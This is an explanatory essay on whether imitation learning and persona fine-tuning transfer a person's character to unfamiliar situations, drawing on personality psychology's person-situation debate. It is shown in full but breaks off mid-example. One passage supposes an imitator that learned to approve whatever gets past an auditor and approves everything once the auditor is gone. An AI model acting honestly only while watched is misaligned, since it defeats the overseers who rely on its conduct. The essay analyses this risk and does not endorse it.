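# Does imitating a person's behavior carry their character into unfamiliar situations?

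## The question and the terms it needs

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behavior, usually a person's. Robots learn movements this way, and language models learn to write like a particular person. The person who supplies the record is the target person, and the trained system is the imitator. An imitator might pick up only the behavior in the record, or it might also pick up the character the behavior came from. The difference starts to matter when the imitator gets work the target person never did.

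Suppose a company has a purchasing clerk who has been honest for five years. The clerk reads purchase requests, asks questions about the odd ones, rejects some and approves the rest. The company trains an imitator on all the clerk's emails and approvals, then gives it sole control of an unaudited budget far larger than any the clerk ever handled. What would have to be true for the imitator to act as the clerk would?

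Companies already have the data to build such imitators. Smalley's *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a US bankruptcy judge let the defunct airline sell its former employees' data, including an estimated 100 million emails, to Google for AI training. Google agreed to have the data de-identified, so nobody should be able to use it to copy a particular Spirit clerk. Other firms do want to copy particular people. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, fed an AI agent his interviews, public writing and internal communications, then let more than 1,000 employees consult it. Sensay, a start-up in the same article, plans to make AI versions of departing employees. These doubles talk and give advice, but do not spend money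 as the clerk's imitator would.

### Behavioral cloning

The simplest way to train the imitator is behavioral cloning, which *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) credits to Pomerleau (1989). It treats imitation as supervised learning, which means learning from examples labeled with the right answer. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes the method roughly as follows.

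Break the clerk's archive into pairs. Each pair holds a situation $s$, which is everything the imitator gets to see at that moment (the request, the attached quote, the earlier emails in the thread), and an action $a$, which is what the clerk then did. A policy is a rule that takes a situation and returns a probability for every possible action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The clerk has a policy in this sense too, but nobody can inspect it, and the archive holds only its results. The imitator's policy is a neural network with a large set of adjustable numbers, $\theta$. Training searches for the numbers that make the clerk's recorded actions as probable as possible:

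$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi(a_j \mid s_j, \theta)$$

Here $M$ is the number of pairs. If the pairs were independent, multiplying their probabilities would give the probability of the clerk's whole sequence of actions. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, which computers handle better and which peaks at the same $\theta$. Independence is a simplification, since one email leads to the next.

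Suppose the archive contains ten nearly identical requests for printer paper, of which the clerk approved nine and queried one. If the imitator approves such requests with probability $p$, the formula gives it a score of $9 \ln p + \ln(1-p)$ on them. The score is highest at $p = 0.9$, where it is about −3.25, compared with −6.93 at $p = 0.5$ and −4.70 at $p = 0.99$. So training pushes the imitator to approve and query such requests as often as the clerk did.

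The sum includes only the recorded pairs, so training never directly evaluates how the imitator would respond to a request unlike any in the archive. The network will still return probabilities for such a request, as it does for any input, and those probabilities will depend on what it learned from the recorded pairs.

The clerk's reasons do not appear in the formula either. The objective does not require the imitator to learn them, but a network may still learn something like them if doing so helps it predict the actions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, therefore slightly overstates the case when it concludes that an imitating model copies the expert's path without learning why the path was good, or what to do when no example fits.

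### Personas by prompt and by fine-tuning

Most of a clerk's archive is text, so a language model is the natural imitator. Text generation fits the scheme above fairly well. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token (a word or a piece of one) as the action. Training a model to give high probability to each token the clerk wrote is then behavioral cloning in which each action is a single token.

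Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that predicting a story or a forum argument well takes some model of the people in it, including their goals and personality traits. In their view, a pretrained model can already simulate many characters, and the remaining task is to get one of them. Researchers call such a character a persona, which *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines as a consistent set of tendencies across responses, distinct from the instructions that call it up.

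One way to give a model a persona is to describe it in a prompt placed before every request. The prompt might say that the model is a careful purchasing clerk, and perhaps include a few of the clerk's old emails as samples. This makes continuations that fit such a clerk more probable than others, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the persona disappears when the prompt is removed.

Fine-tuning instead trains the model further on examples of the persona's responses, which changes the model's parameters. The model can then show the persona's tendencies without being given a description of the persona. When the examples are the clerk's own emails, persona fine-tuning is behavioral cloning.

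Developers also fine-tune models toward invented characters, and must create the archive that a real person would already have. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) starts with about ten first-person statements describing a character. A teacher model reads the statements and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model being trained answers the same prompts without seeing the statements. Training then shifts the second model toward the teacher's answers and away from its own. Afterwards, that model writes 12,000 transcripts for a final round of fine-tuning, some of them reflections on its own character and others conversations with itself.

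*AI YOU Town* (2026), which uses prompting for its digital twins, lists the practical trade-offs between prompting and fine-tuning. Prompts need no training and are easy to move between models. Fine-tuning can make a persona more faithful, but it takes far more computation, transfers poorly between personas and may damage the model's general abilities.

For the clerk, the more important difference is where the missing detail comes from. A short prompt specifies a type of person, and the model fills in the rest from what it has learned about careful clerks in general. Five years of email can supply what is peculiar to this clerk. A very long prompt that included much of that email would fall somewhere in between.

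### Dispositions and distribution shift

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way if certain conditions arise, whether or not they ever do. Philosophers usually start with objects. In the simplest analysis discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. A glass that nobody ever strikes is still fragile. Similarly, the clerk may already have a disposition regarding unaudited money, despite never having handled any.

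The encyclopedia's counterexamples to that analysis also apply fairly well to the office. Packing material masks a glass's fragility by keeping the glass from breaking when struck. Similarly, a manager who overruled every refusal would mask the clerk's strictness, because the approvals on file would look lax. In mimicry, a thing seems to have a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would break when struck if someone who hated the sound were standing by, ready to tear it apart. An auditor can similarly cause a dishonest clerk's books to come out clean, making the clerk look honest.

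The philosopher Martin describes a live electrical wire with a device attached that makes it dead as soon as something touches it. Sole control of a large budget might similarly remove a person's honesty just when it is needed.

An imitator learns from behavior that contains both masks and mimics. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the general point that a language model's outputs under a sample of conditions are not enough to determine which dispositions produced them.

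This would matter less if the imitator encountered only situations the clerk had already handled. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in the training data and those the imitator encounters in use, and in the clerk's case it can arise in two ways.

A shift to unfamiliar situations can come from changes in the world, for example when the company changes the clerk's job. The sums grow, the auditor disappears, and construction contracts may replace printer paper. Even an imitator that matched the clerk perfectly on every old request would face this shift.

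The imitator can also create unfamiliar situations itself, even if the job stays the same. Suppose it approves an inflated quote that the clerk would have queried. The supplier notices and sends a bigger one. The next month's inbox then contains kinds of requests the clerk never received, because the clerk would have queried the first quote. The imitator wasn't trained on anything like them, so it makes more mistakes, and the inbox becomes even less like the clerk's. Santana describes errors compounding in this way, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) attributes the worst of this to feedback between the imitator's decisions and its later inputs.

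An imitator that reads its own past emails is especially prone to drift. The clerk's earlier approval of a supplier was good evidence that the supplier was sound, because the clerk had checked, but an earlier approval by the imitator may simply have been a mistake. Better accuracy on familiar requests reduces this kind of drift, but it doesn't help when the company changes what the job involves.

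### What "carrying character" could mean

Saying that an imitator "has the clerk's character" doesn't specify what would count as having it. The psychologists Mischel and Shoda (1995) offer a more exact way to describe character in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*. On a chart with kinds of situation along the bottom and the amount of some behavior up the side, a person's line has a height and a shape, and something in the person produces both.

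The least an imitator could carry over is the height, or trait level, which is how much of the behavior the person shows on average relative to other people. For example, we can measure strictness as the share of requests that the clerk queries. The figures below are invented.

| | 900 routine requests | 100 urgent requests from senior managers | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 18 queried (2%) | 82 queried (82%) | 100 queried (10%) |
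| Imitator | 90 queried (10%) | 10 queried (10%) | 100 queried (10%) |

If most clerks query 4% of requests, the clerk and the imitator are both stricter than most, and by the same margin. But the imitator lets through nearly all the requests that the clerk would have stopped. Behavioral cloning should prevent this, since it grades the imitator situation by situation, but it can't when the archive omits whatever led the clerk to query a request. If the managers applied their pressure by telephone, and the written requests show neither rank nor urgency, the imitator can't tell the two kinds of request apart. It then scores best by querying at a flat rate of 10%, by the same arithmetic as with the printer paper. A prompt that only asks for a strict clerk could produce a similar result.

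An if-then profile is a person's stable pattern of showing more of a behavior in some kinds of situation and less in others. Mischel and Shoda illustrate it with a woman who becomes irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her and a man who is happier left alone and becomes irritated when people tell him personal stories. The two can be equally irritable overall, but she is the irritated one where hardly anyone starts a conversation, and he is the irritated one where people are chatty.

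In Mischel and Shoda's theory, the psychological basis is a single system that generates both height (the average) and shape (the pattern around it). It consists of a person's ways of categorizing situations and people, expectations and beliefs, feelings, goals and values, and skills and plans for acting on them. How these are connected matters as much as which ones are present.

An imitator could match the clerk's height and shape throughout the old job and still lack the basis. Suppose the archive does show rank and urgency, and the imitator queries 2% of the routine requests and 82% of the urgent ones, and the right ones each time. The clerk's reason for querying them was a belief that the money belongs to other people and tends to go missing when someone important is in a hurry. The imitator's network may have learned instead to approve whatever will get past the auditor. Suppose also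 that there was an auditor for those five years, who would have caught everything the clerk thought improper. The two rules then agree on every pair in the archive and get the same score.

The clerk's conviction still applies to the new budget, but the other rule now leads to approving every request, because there is no auditor to catch any of them. The network could also fail without having learned to get past an auditor. It might have learned to approve any request with a matching purchase order, a listed supplier and a sum under the limit. If the new job has no purchase orders and no limit, the network lacks its usual cues and its output is arbitrary.

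This is why only the psychological basis offers grounds for predicting behavior in situations unlike any in the record. A trait level is an average over situations that did occur, and people's behavior varies so much between situations that the average poorly predicts what they will do in any single new one.

An if-then profile does better, but how much better depends on how one sorts the situations. Mischel and Shoda point out that patterns tied to named settings, such as dining halls or arithmetic tests, have limited reach even when they are very stable. Patterns tied to psychological features, such as being criticized, can predict behavior in any setting that has the feature. The clerk's old profile therefore covers a senior manager in a hurry at the new job, but it has no entry for being the only person who will ever look at the accounts. Filling in that entry requires something that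 can generate new entries, which neither an average nor a list of past patterns can do. Even deciding which features of the new job matter depends on how the clerk reads situations, which is part of the basis.

Still, the promise is limited. An imitator with the clerk's psychological basis would do what the clerk would do, which might be bad. The clerk may lack the skills to handle construction contracts. Mischel and Shoda expect the system to stay stable only if there is no new learning, development or biochemical change, and a person could learn a lot from a few months of unmonitored spending.

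The training objective alone does not determine whether behavioral cloning delivers the basis at all. The reason for optimism is pretraining. If predicting people well requires a model of their beliefs and goals, as Marks and colleagues hold, then a language model fine-tuned on the archive might come to predict the emails by modeling an honest person who would write them. But a person who is merely careful around auditors would have written the same emails, and human writing includes many people of both kinds.

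## How consistent people's behavior is across situations

The clerk's imitator learns from what the clerk did in one job and then must act in another. If people who are honest in one situation are often dishonest in the next, even a perfect copy of the clerk's old habits would be weak evidence of honesty with the unaudited budget. Since the 1920s, psychologists have studied how consistently people behave across situations, and they usually report the result as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation is 1 when two measurements rise and fall exactly together, and 0 when they have no tendency to rise or fall together.

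### Consistency and stability

Cross-situational consistency is the correlation, across people, between behavior in one situation and behavior of the same kind in another. To measure it for strictness, one could score a hundred purchasing clerks on how closely they check orders for office supplies and how closely they check travel claims. The correlation is high if the clerks who are strictest about supplies are also the strictest about travel. It would still be high even if every clerk were much laxer about travel, because it depends only on how the clerks compare with each other. Krahé (1992), in *Personality and Social Psychology*, calls this relative consistency. Absolute consistency would mean acting the same way everywhere, which even psychologists who believe in traits don't expect.

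Temporal stability is the correlation between people's behavior in a situation and their behavior in the same situation later, such as how clerks handle supplies in March and in September. It can be high even when cross-situational consistency is low. Each clerk might have a fixed habit for supplies and an unrelated fixed habit for travel. An imitator trained on the supplies archive would then learn the first habit but have no basis for inferring the second.

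One clerk's archive isn't enough to measure cross-situational consistency, because calculating the correlation requires data on other clerks. The correlation also describes the group rather than each member. Krahé gives the example of four people, two of whom change dramatically between situations while the others stay much the same. The ranking shifts and the correlation falls, even though half the group was consistent.

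### From schoolroom cheating to college punctuality

Time's *Education Cheater Children* describes an early experiment by Mark May, a researcher at Columbia's Teachers College, on 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school. Three percent of the children cheated when teachers watched closely, and more did when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. This shows that supervision affects how many children cheat, but not whether the same children cheat in different settings.

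May and Hugh Hartshorne took up that second question in *Studies in the Nature of Character* (1928), which tested more than 10,000 schoolchildren. They gave the children opportunities to cheat or steal with no apparent risk of getting caught. In some tests, the researchers secretly copied the children's answers, then handed back the papers with a key and let the children grade themselves. They then compared the two versions to see who had changed an answer.

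*Against Moral Character Evaluations* (Vranas 2009) reports that scores on the various honesty tests correlated at about .26 on average. Squaring that correlation shows that scores on one test account for about 7 percent of the variation in scores on another. If two children are picked at random and scores follow a bell curve, the child who was more honest on the first test has a probability of ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π of also being more honest on the second, where *r* is the correlation. For .26, that is 58 percent, compared with 50 percent if the scores were uncorrelated.

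Later studies of other behavior found even less consistency. Vranas reports an average correlation of .14 among Newcomb's measures of introversion and extraversion in 51 "problem boys" (1929), and .19 among the times 307 college students arrived at class, breakfast, church and elsewhere in Dudycha's study of punctuality (1936).

Walter Mischel brought such findings together in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), and the argument that followed became known as the person-situation debate. The book's well-known figure of about .3 covers two kinds of correlation. One is between behavior in one situation and behavior in another, where Mischel found nothing higher than about .3 to .4, according to Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004). This kind bears on an imitator trained on a person's recorded acts. The other, which Mischel called the "personality coefficient",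 is the correlation of .20 to .30 that recurs between a personality questionnaire and anything measured by other means (quoted in Funder, *Persons, behaviors and situations*, 2009). It is closer to the case of a model given only the person's questionnaire answers in a prompt.

Mischel and Peake later looked for consistency across situations in data from Carleton College, where researchers monitored 63 undergraduates over ten weeks for conscientious and friendly behavior. Vranas gives average correlations of .08 for conscientiousness and .05 for friendliness. Yet Krahé reports that the same kinds of behavior were very stable when the same or similar situations recurred. Mischel and Peake proposed that psychologists stop searching for consistency across situations and treat the issue as one of stability over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*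 explains that philosophers who doubt that most people have broad virtues similarly accept stable traits in narrow situations, such as eating at home.

### What averaging does

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that psychologists had been measuring traits badly. One act is a poor measure of conscientiousness for the same reason that one exam question is a poor measure of mathematical ability. In a follow-up paper, he concluded that single items of behavior tend to be too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad trait. He proposed averaging many acts so that the chance influences on each one cancel out.

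Buss and Craik's *Act Frequency Approach* (1983) makes total counts of a person's acts over a period the basic unit of personality research. In its example, an observer tallies two people's dominant acts for a week. The person with the higher tally counts as more dominant, and the forecast is simply that this person will keep performing dominant acts at a higher rate.

The effect of averaging follows from a little algebra. Score each act so that, across people, the scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose that any two acts correlate at $r$. The average of $k$ acts then has a variance of $(1+(k-1)r)/k$, which shrinks toward $r$ as more acts go in, because what a person's acts have in common stays while the rest cancels out. Take a second average of $k$ different acts by the same people. The covariance of the two averages is $r$, and dividing it by their variance gives their correlation:

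$$R = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists had used for decades to calculate how much more reliable a longer test is. If single acts correlate at .2, averages of 10 acts correlate at 2/2.8, or .71, and averages of 100 acts correlate at .96. So a correlation that looks negligible between single acts is enough to produce large, lasting differences between people's averages.

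The formula assumes that both averages draw on the same pool of situations, which is no longer true after a change of job. Suppose two decisions within either job correlate at .4 across clerks, while a decision in the old job and one in the new job correlate at only .1. Averages of 10 decisions from each job then correlate at .22, and no amount of averaging raises the figure above .1/.4, or .25. Averaging reduces chance variation within each job but not the difference between the jobs. Averages can therefore be very stable over time without showing much consistency across situations, which was the main point of Mischel and Peake's disagreement with Epstein.

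### The ceiling on predicting one new act

Even within a single pool of situations, averaging the past does much less for predicting one future act than it does for predicting a future average. The new act has a variance of 1, because nothing has canceled out its accidents. Its covariance with the old average is again $r$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the old average gives

$$\rho = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}}$$

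As $k$ grows, this approaches $\sqrt{r}$ and never exceeds it. With $r = .2$, the two kinds of prediction come apart quickly.

| Acts in the record | Correlation with another average of as many acts | Correlation with one new act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 10 | .71 | .38 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .45 |

Going from 10 acts to 100 adds only .06 to the last column, and going beyond 100 adds almost nothing. Even a perfectly measured trait level would account for only a fifth of the differences between people on the next act. In the earlier comparison of two people, the one with the higher trait level would show more of the behavior on that occasion about 65 percent of the time.

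The ceiling rises with the correlation between single acts. Hartshorne and May's correlation of .26 gives a ceiling of .51, and the Carleton figure for conscientiousness gives a ceiling of .28. If the new act comes from a different pool, as in the example of the two jobs, the ceiling is $.1/\sqrt{.4}$, or .16.

This means that a longer archive is no substitute for knowing how the clerk responds to a particular kind of request. From five years of emails, the employer can establish very precisely that the clerk is stricter than most. That average would help the employer estimate how many of next year's requests the clerk will query. It is a poor guide to how the clerk will respond when somebody asks for the whole budget, a case that matters because a single act can cause most of the damage when the budget is unaudited.

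The ceiling applies only to predictions based on trait level, though. A longer archive may also cover more kinds of situations, which would help an imitator learn the clerk's if-then profile.

Behavior can also be predictable when the correlation is low, because the correlation measures differences between people, and in many situations people hardly differ. Nearly every clerk would refuse to wire company money to a stranger's private account, so an imitator could get that request right from general knowledge of clerks, without knowing anything about the particular clerk. That general knowledge isn't enough for requests that honest-looking clerks would handle differently.

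### Reports from daily life

The early studies compared a few behaviors that researchers had picked, while Fleeson followed people through their ordinary days. Participants in this kind of research carry a small device for a few weeks and rate their current behavior several times a day, from 1 to 7, on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. Each rating is a state. Over time, the ratings for each trait form a distribution that shows how often the person acted at each level, and Fleeson proposes treating this whole distribution as the trait.

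The distributions were wide. A typical person's behavior varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other. It also varied as much as the person's emotions, which most people think of as passing states. *How Stable, Really?* reviews later work by Fleeson and Gallagher that had the same result. It quotes their finding that the typical individual "routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states", which means that an introvert regularly acts like an extravert for half an hour.

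The centers of the distributions hardly moved. People's average for one week correlated with their average for another at around .9, which Fleeson calls among the highest correlations in psychology. This is less surprising given that each weekly average combines 35 reports, five a day. By the Spearman-Brown formula, such averages would correlate at .9 even if single reports correlated at only .2.

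Two ordinary weeks in someone's life also contain much the same mix of situations, so a correlation of .9 between them doesn't tell us how stable the average would be after a new job or a move abroad. A better test separates the reports by situation, as Diener and Larsen (1984) did in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*. They gave 42 students at the University of Illinois watches that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. At each alarm, the students recorded how they felt and what they were doing, for a total of 3,512 reports. Diener and Larsen then compared each student's reports across three pairs of situations: work and recreation, being with others and being alone, and novel and typical situations.

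The figures below compare work with recreation, using about 28 reports per student for each. Diener and Larsen corrected the figures for measurement error. They estimated the single-report correlations by working back from the averages.

| What the student reported | Averages | Single reports |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | .98 | .67 |
| Negative feelings | .81 | .13 |
| Positive feelings | .77 | .11 |
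| Physical activity | .54 | .04 |
| Productivity | .19 | .01 |
| Sociability | .01 | .00 |

Averaging many reports makes students' feelings consistent across situations, much as Epstein would have predicted, but it doesn't do the same for sociability. Even over weeks of reports, students who felt sociable during recreation were no more likely than others to feel sociable at work. Life satisfaction is consistent even between single reports, but it is a standing judgment about one's life, which students don't have to form anew each time an alarm prompts them to report. Productivity is closer to what an employer would want an imitator to carry over, and the correlation between single reports of it is practically zero.

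They also found that, across 32 measures, those that were more stable over time were more consistent across situations, with a correlation of .81. A record can show which of a person's tendencies are stable, so it may hint at which will carry over to other situations. Some students were also more consistent than others. Those who behaved similarly alone and in company tended to behave similarly at work and at play, so records of equal length might be a much better guide to one person than to another.

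Diener and Larsen also found that feelings and productivity were less stable in novel situations than in typical ones. For productivity, the correlation between the first three weeks and the next three was .36 in novel situations and .72 in typical ones. This comparison is shaky because each student reported an average of only 24 novel occasions and 57 typical ones.

Newer studies give higher correlations for momentary behavior, at least when people rate themselves. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that differences between people made up 48 percent of the variation in momentary extraversion and 58 percent in agreeableness. Two randomly chosen reports by the same people should therefore correlate at .48 for extraversion and .58 for agreeableness, and the ceilings for predicting a single report from a stable trait would be about .69 and .76. Predictions from personality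 tests fall far short of these ceilings. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* reports a correlation of only .21 between people's trait scores and single reports of extraversion.

Self-ratings may make people look steadier than they are. Someone who firmly believes they are outgoing might report outgoing behavior regardless of what they did that hour. Diener and Larsen checked for something similar by measuring how each student used the rating scale and how strongly each wanted to make a good impression. Adjusting for both lowered the three-week stability of positive feelings only from .79 to .76. Fleeson and Law (2015), in *Trait enactments as density distributions*, used outside observers to separate the effects of the person acting, the situation and the rater. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter by Funder, cites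 their study for the view that people are consistent relative to one another, even though everyone's behavior changes with the situation.

### What the two sides now accept

According to Fleeson, the two sides settled the debate by each conceding a point. Psychologists who defended traits conceded that traits aren't very useful for predicting what someone does at a given moment. Those who stressed situations conceded that traits predict a person's average behavior over a longer period very well. Mischel ended up close to this position. He and Shoda write that psychologists widely accept that correlations across situations are typically low but above zero, and they agree that averages of behavior over many situations can correlate very highly.

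Funder wrote in 2009 that the serious scientific debate had ended decades earlier. According to the textbook chapter, however, it continues less openly, mostly over whether a correlation of .3 or .4 is small. Funder argues that it isn't, by comparing it with the effects of situations. On the same scale, the effects in some classic experiments, including Milgram's on obedience, are about .4 or less, and the typical situational effect in social psychology is about .21. Anyone who dismisses personality because of its low correlations would therefore also have to dismiss most of the evidence for the power of situations.

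Funder also points out that a correlation of .40 allows correct predictions 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That figure applies when the trait and the outcome are both yes-or-no and each splits people evenly. If both are instead measured on a scale and follow a bell curve, predictions of whether someone falls in the upper or lower half are correct 63 percent of the time. Mõttus, in *Does a correlation say anything about an individual?*, is more pessimistic about individual cases. Even when two traits have a sizable correlation, most people in the highest of three groups on one trait are not in the highest group on the other.

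The two readings lead Funder and Fleeson to different predictions about the most talkative people at a party. Funder writes that the most talkative person there will probably also be the most talkative in line at the Department of Motor Vehicles. Fleeson thinks the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. With a correlation of .3 to .4, Fleeson is closer to right for a roomful of people. The most talkative guest is more likely than any other guest to be the most talkative elsewhere, but probably won't be. Of two guests, the one who talks more at the party has a 60 to 63 percent chance of talking more in the other situation.

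Mischel and Shoda's remaining objection is that averaging discards a person's if-then profile as error. They compare this to studying climate and ignoring weather. It is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who stopped there would never learn what produces a particular storm.

*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* summarizes studies in which Dutch and Italian students described their behavior in a wide range of situations. Differences in people's overall trait levels accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in one study and 20 percent in another. Differences in their if-then profiles accounted for about as much in each study.

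## If-then patterns as the stable part of personality

A person's behavior may be inconsistent across situations mostly by chance, or because it follows a personal pattern that recurs in the same kinds of situation. An imitator could learn such a pattern but nothing useful from chance variation. To tell the two apart, researchers have to observe the same people in the same kinds of situation at least twice.

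### The summer camp

Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright observed children at a residential summer camp and published the results in 1994. Mischel and Shoda describe the study in detail. The children were 7 to 13 years old, and observers followed each of them for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. Mischel's *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* (2004) describes the camp as a treatment program for children with behavior problems, particularly aggression and poor self-regulation.

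The researchers first decided what to count as a situation. They asked children and staff to describe particular campers and collected the conditions people attached, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses." These conditions repeatedly distinguished pleasant encounters from unpleasant ones, and encounters with other children from those with adult counselors. The researchers then chose five kinds of encounter that happened all over the camp. In the three unpleasant ones, a peer teased, provoked or threatened the child, an adult gave a warning, or an adult imposed a time-out. In the two pleasant ones, a peer made a friendly approach or an adult gave praise.

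Raw counts of how each child responded would have produced stable patterns for an uninteresting reason. Nearly every child is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so nearly every child's chart would have the same peaks in July as in August. The researchers therefore standardized the scores within each situation:

$$z_{is} = \frac{x_{is} - m_s}{d_s}$$

Here $x_{is}$ is how often child $i$ shows the behavior in situation $s$, $m_s$ is the average across all the children in that situation, and $d_s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the children differ. If teasing makes every child more aggressive by the same amount, $m_s$ rises by that amount and no child's $z$ changes. A child who is one standard deviation more aggressive than average in every situation has a $z$ of 1 throughout, which plots as a flat line.

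The next step was to split each child's encounters into two separate sets, plot the child's line for each set, and correlate the two lines across the five situations. A correlation ignores the overall height of both lines, so this step removes the child's general trait level. The situation's general effect had already been removed, so only chance and the child's own if-then profile can still shape the lines. Chance affects the two lines independently, so if it were the only influence, the correlations would average zero.

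The table gives the average correlations, which Mischel and Shoda call profile stabilities. The last column gives the averages calculated from the three unpleasant situations alone.

| Behavior | All five situations | Three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |
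| Physical aggression | not calculated | .32 |

Physical aggression has no figure for all five situations because only one child all summer became physically aggressive after praise from an adult.

Verbal aggression and compliance had moderately stable profiles, but the other two results are weak. A child's pattern of prosocial talk in one set of encounters barely predicts the pattern in the other, with a correlation of .19, and the correlation for whining falls nearly to zero when the pleasant situations are excluded. Longer observation would help somewhat. By the Spearman-Brown formula, profiles based on the whole summer would have a reliability of roughly .64 for verbal aggression, but still only .32 for prosocial talk.

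The last column shows that the profiles for verbal aggression and compliance are just as stable when every situation is unpleasant. So a general tendency to react more than other children to anything unpleasant doesn't explain their stability across the five situations. Some children reliably respond differently to teasing than to a warning, even compared with how other children respond to each.

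Mischel and Shoda illustrate this with two campers. Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below average when a peer approached in a friendly way. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the other campers, when peers were friendly, and not particularly aggressive when warned. Their profile stabilities were .89 and .49. These cases are illustrations more than evidence, because each profile has only five points, and with so few, chance alone produces correlations with a standard deviation of .5. Without the group average, Child 28's result would be unremarkable.

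A more basic limit of the study is that both sets of encounters came from the same summer, with the same counselors and campers, and the children were there because of problems with aggression. The results show that if-then profiles recur at camp, but not that they hold at home.

Mischel and Shoda looked for stable if-then profiles in the Carleton College data on conscientiousness and found them in only some of the students. Profile stability averaged nearly .5 among students who considered themselves consistent and was trivial among those who considered themselves inconsistent. The students who felt consistent were no more consistent across situations than the rest, so their impression of themselves seems to have matched the stability of their profiles. This was a reanalysis of old data, but it suggests that people differ in how stable their profiles are, as well as in how consistent they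 are across situations.

### Places and psychological features

Hartshorne and May, Newcomb and others had mostly sorted situations by place and activity. Mischel and Shoda call these nominal situations. All five of the camp's encounters can happen in the dining hall during one lunch, so a child's average there depends on who is at the table. If a boy shouts in the dining hall because older boys tease him, moving him to another table may end the shouting, but it may start again on the school bus in September if someone teases him there.

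Shoda, Mischel and Wright found support in the camp data for sorting situations by their psychological features instead. The children's behavior was more consistent between situations that shared more features. A warning and a time-out, for example, are both unpleasant and both come from an adult, whereas teasing by a peer and praise from an adult differ in both respects. A child's aggression when warned, relative to other children's, should therefore predict their relative aggression in a time-out better than when praised.

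Stable if-then patterns are the main reason in psychology to expect an imitator's behavior to transfer to new settings at all. This reason applies only where the purchasing clerk's new job repeats features of the old one, such as pressure from a senior manager. Mischel sees no theoretical reason to expect a person to behave similarly in two situations unless both mean much the same thing to that person.

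That last condition is hard to meet, because the features must matter to the person whose behavior they are supposed to predict. Mischel and Shoda warn that if researchers pick features that are trivial to the people they study, the resulting profiles will be unstable and meaningless. The same event can also have different features for different people. When someone spills milk on a teenager in a cafeteria line, one teenager may see an accident and another may see teasing. A video of the spill would not show how the teenager interpreted it.

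### From a situation to an act

Mischel and Shoda's cognitive-affective system theory describes what happens between a situation and a response. In one of their examples, a person is waiting for medical test results. The person notices certain features of the situation, which activate an encoding, or interpretation, of it as a threat to their health. The encoding activates other parts of the system, including a belief that nothing can be done, an expectation of bad news and a feeling of anxiety. The anxiety makes the person look for more signs of danger, which strengthens the original encoding. Together, the anxiety and the expectation activate defensive plans, which produce behavior. The behavior may then alter the situation, for example by changing how other people respond, and the process continues.

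Each part of this system can strengthen some of the other parts, suppress some and have no effect on the rest. According to the theory, people differ in how easily each part becomes active and in how the parts connect. The connections stay much the same across situations, but different parts become active. A person can therefore behave completely differently in two situations without having changed.

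Mischel and Shoda simulated such a system to check that it would produce the patterns seen at the camp. They created 100 artificial people who differed only in their connections and in how strongly each feature of a situation affected them, then exposed them to 15 situations. The if-then profiles had an average stability of .66, and 90 of the 100 had stabilities above .20. The exact size of these stabilities means little because it depends on how much randomness the programmers put in. Some of the artificial people also showed more of the behavior overall than others, although the program contained nothing that corresponded to a general trait. A system with no trait in it can therefore produce lasting differences in trait level. The simulation shows only that human personality could work this way.

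Mischel and Shoda's theory adds an explanation to a list of if-then patterns, as in their account of people who are unusually sensitive to rejection. Such a man may be more caring and romantic than most people when he first meets a potential partner. Later, when she pays attention to someone else, he may think that she doesn't love him, expect her to leave, and become angry and controlling. If she is about to leave, he may become tender again. On average, he might seem about as warm as most people. A model trained only on his early letters would predict an unusually gentle husband. The three patterns make more sense if he is afraid of abandonment throughout, since both the tenderness and the control could be attempts to keep her.

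### Two children with the same average

An example with invented figures shows how averages, profiles and the system behind them differ in practice. Suppose Ana and Ben are at a camp where teasing and warnings are equally common. The table gives the share of encounters in which each responds with verbal aggression. The standard deviation among campers is 15 percentage points in both situations.

| | Teased by a peer | Warned by an adult | Average |
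|---|---|---|---|
| All campers | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Ana | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| Ben | 25% | 35% | 30% |

Ana is one standard deviation above the camp's average when teased and one below it when warned. Ben shows the opposite pattern. Both have the same overall average as the camp.

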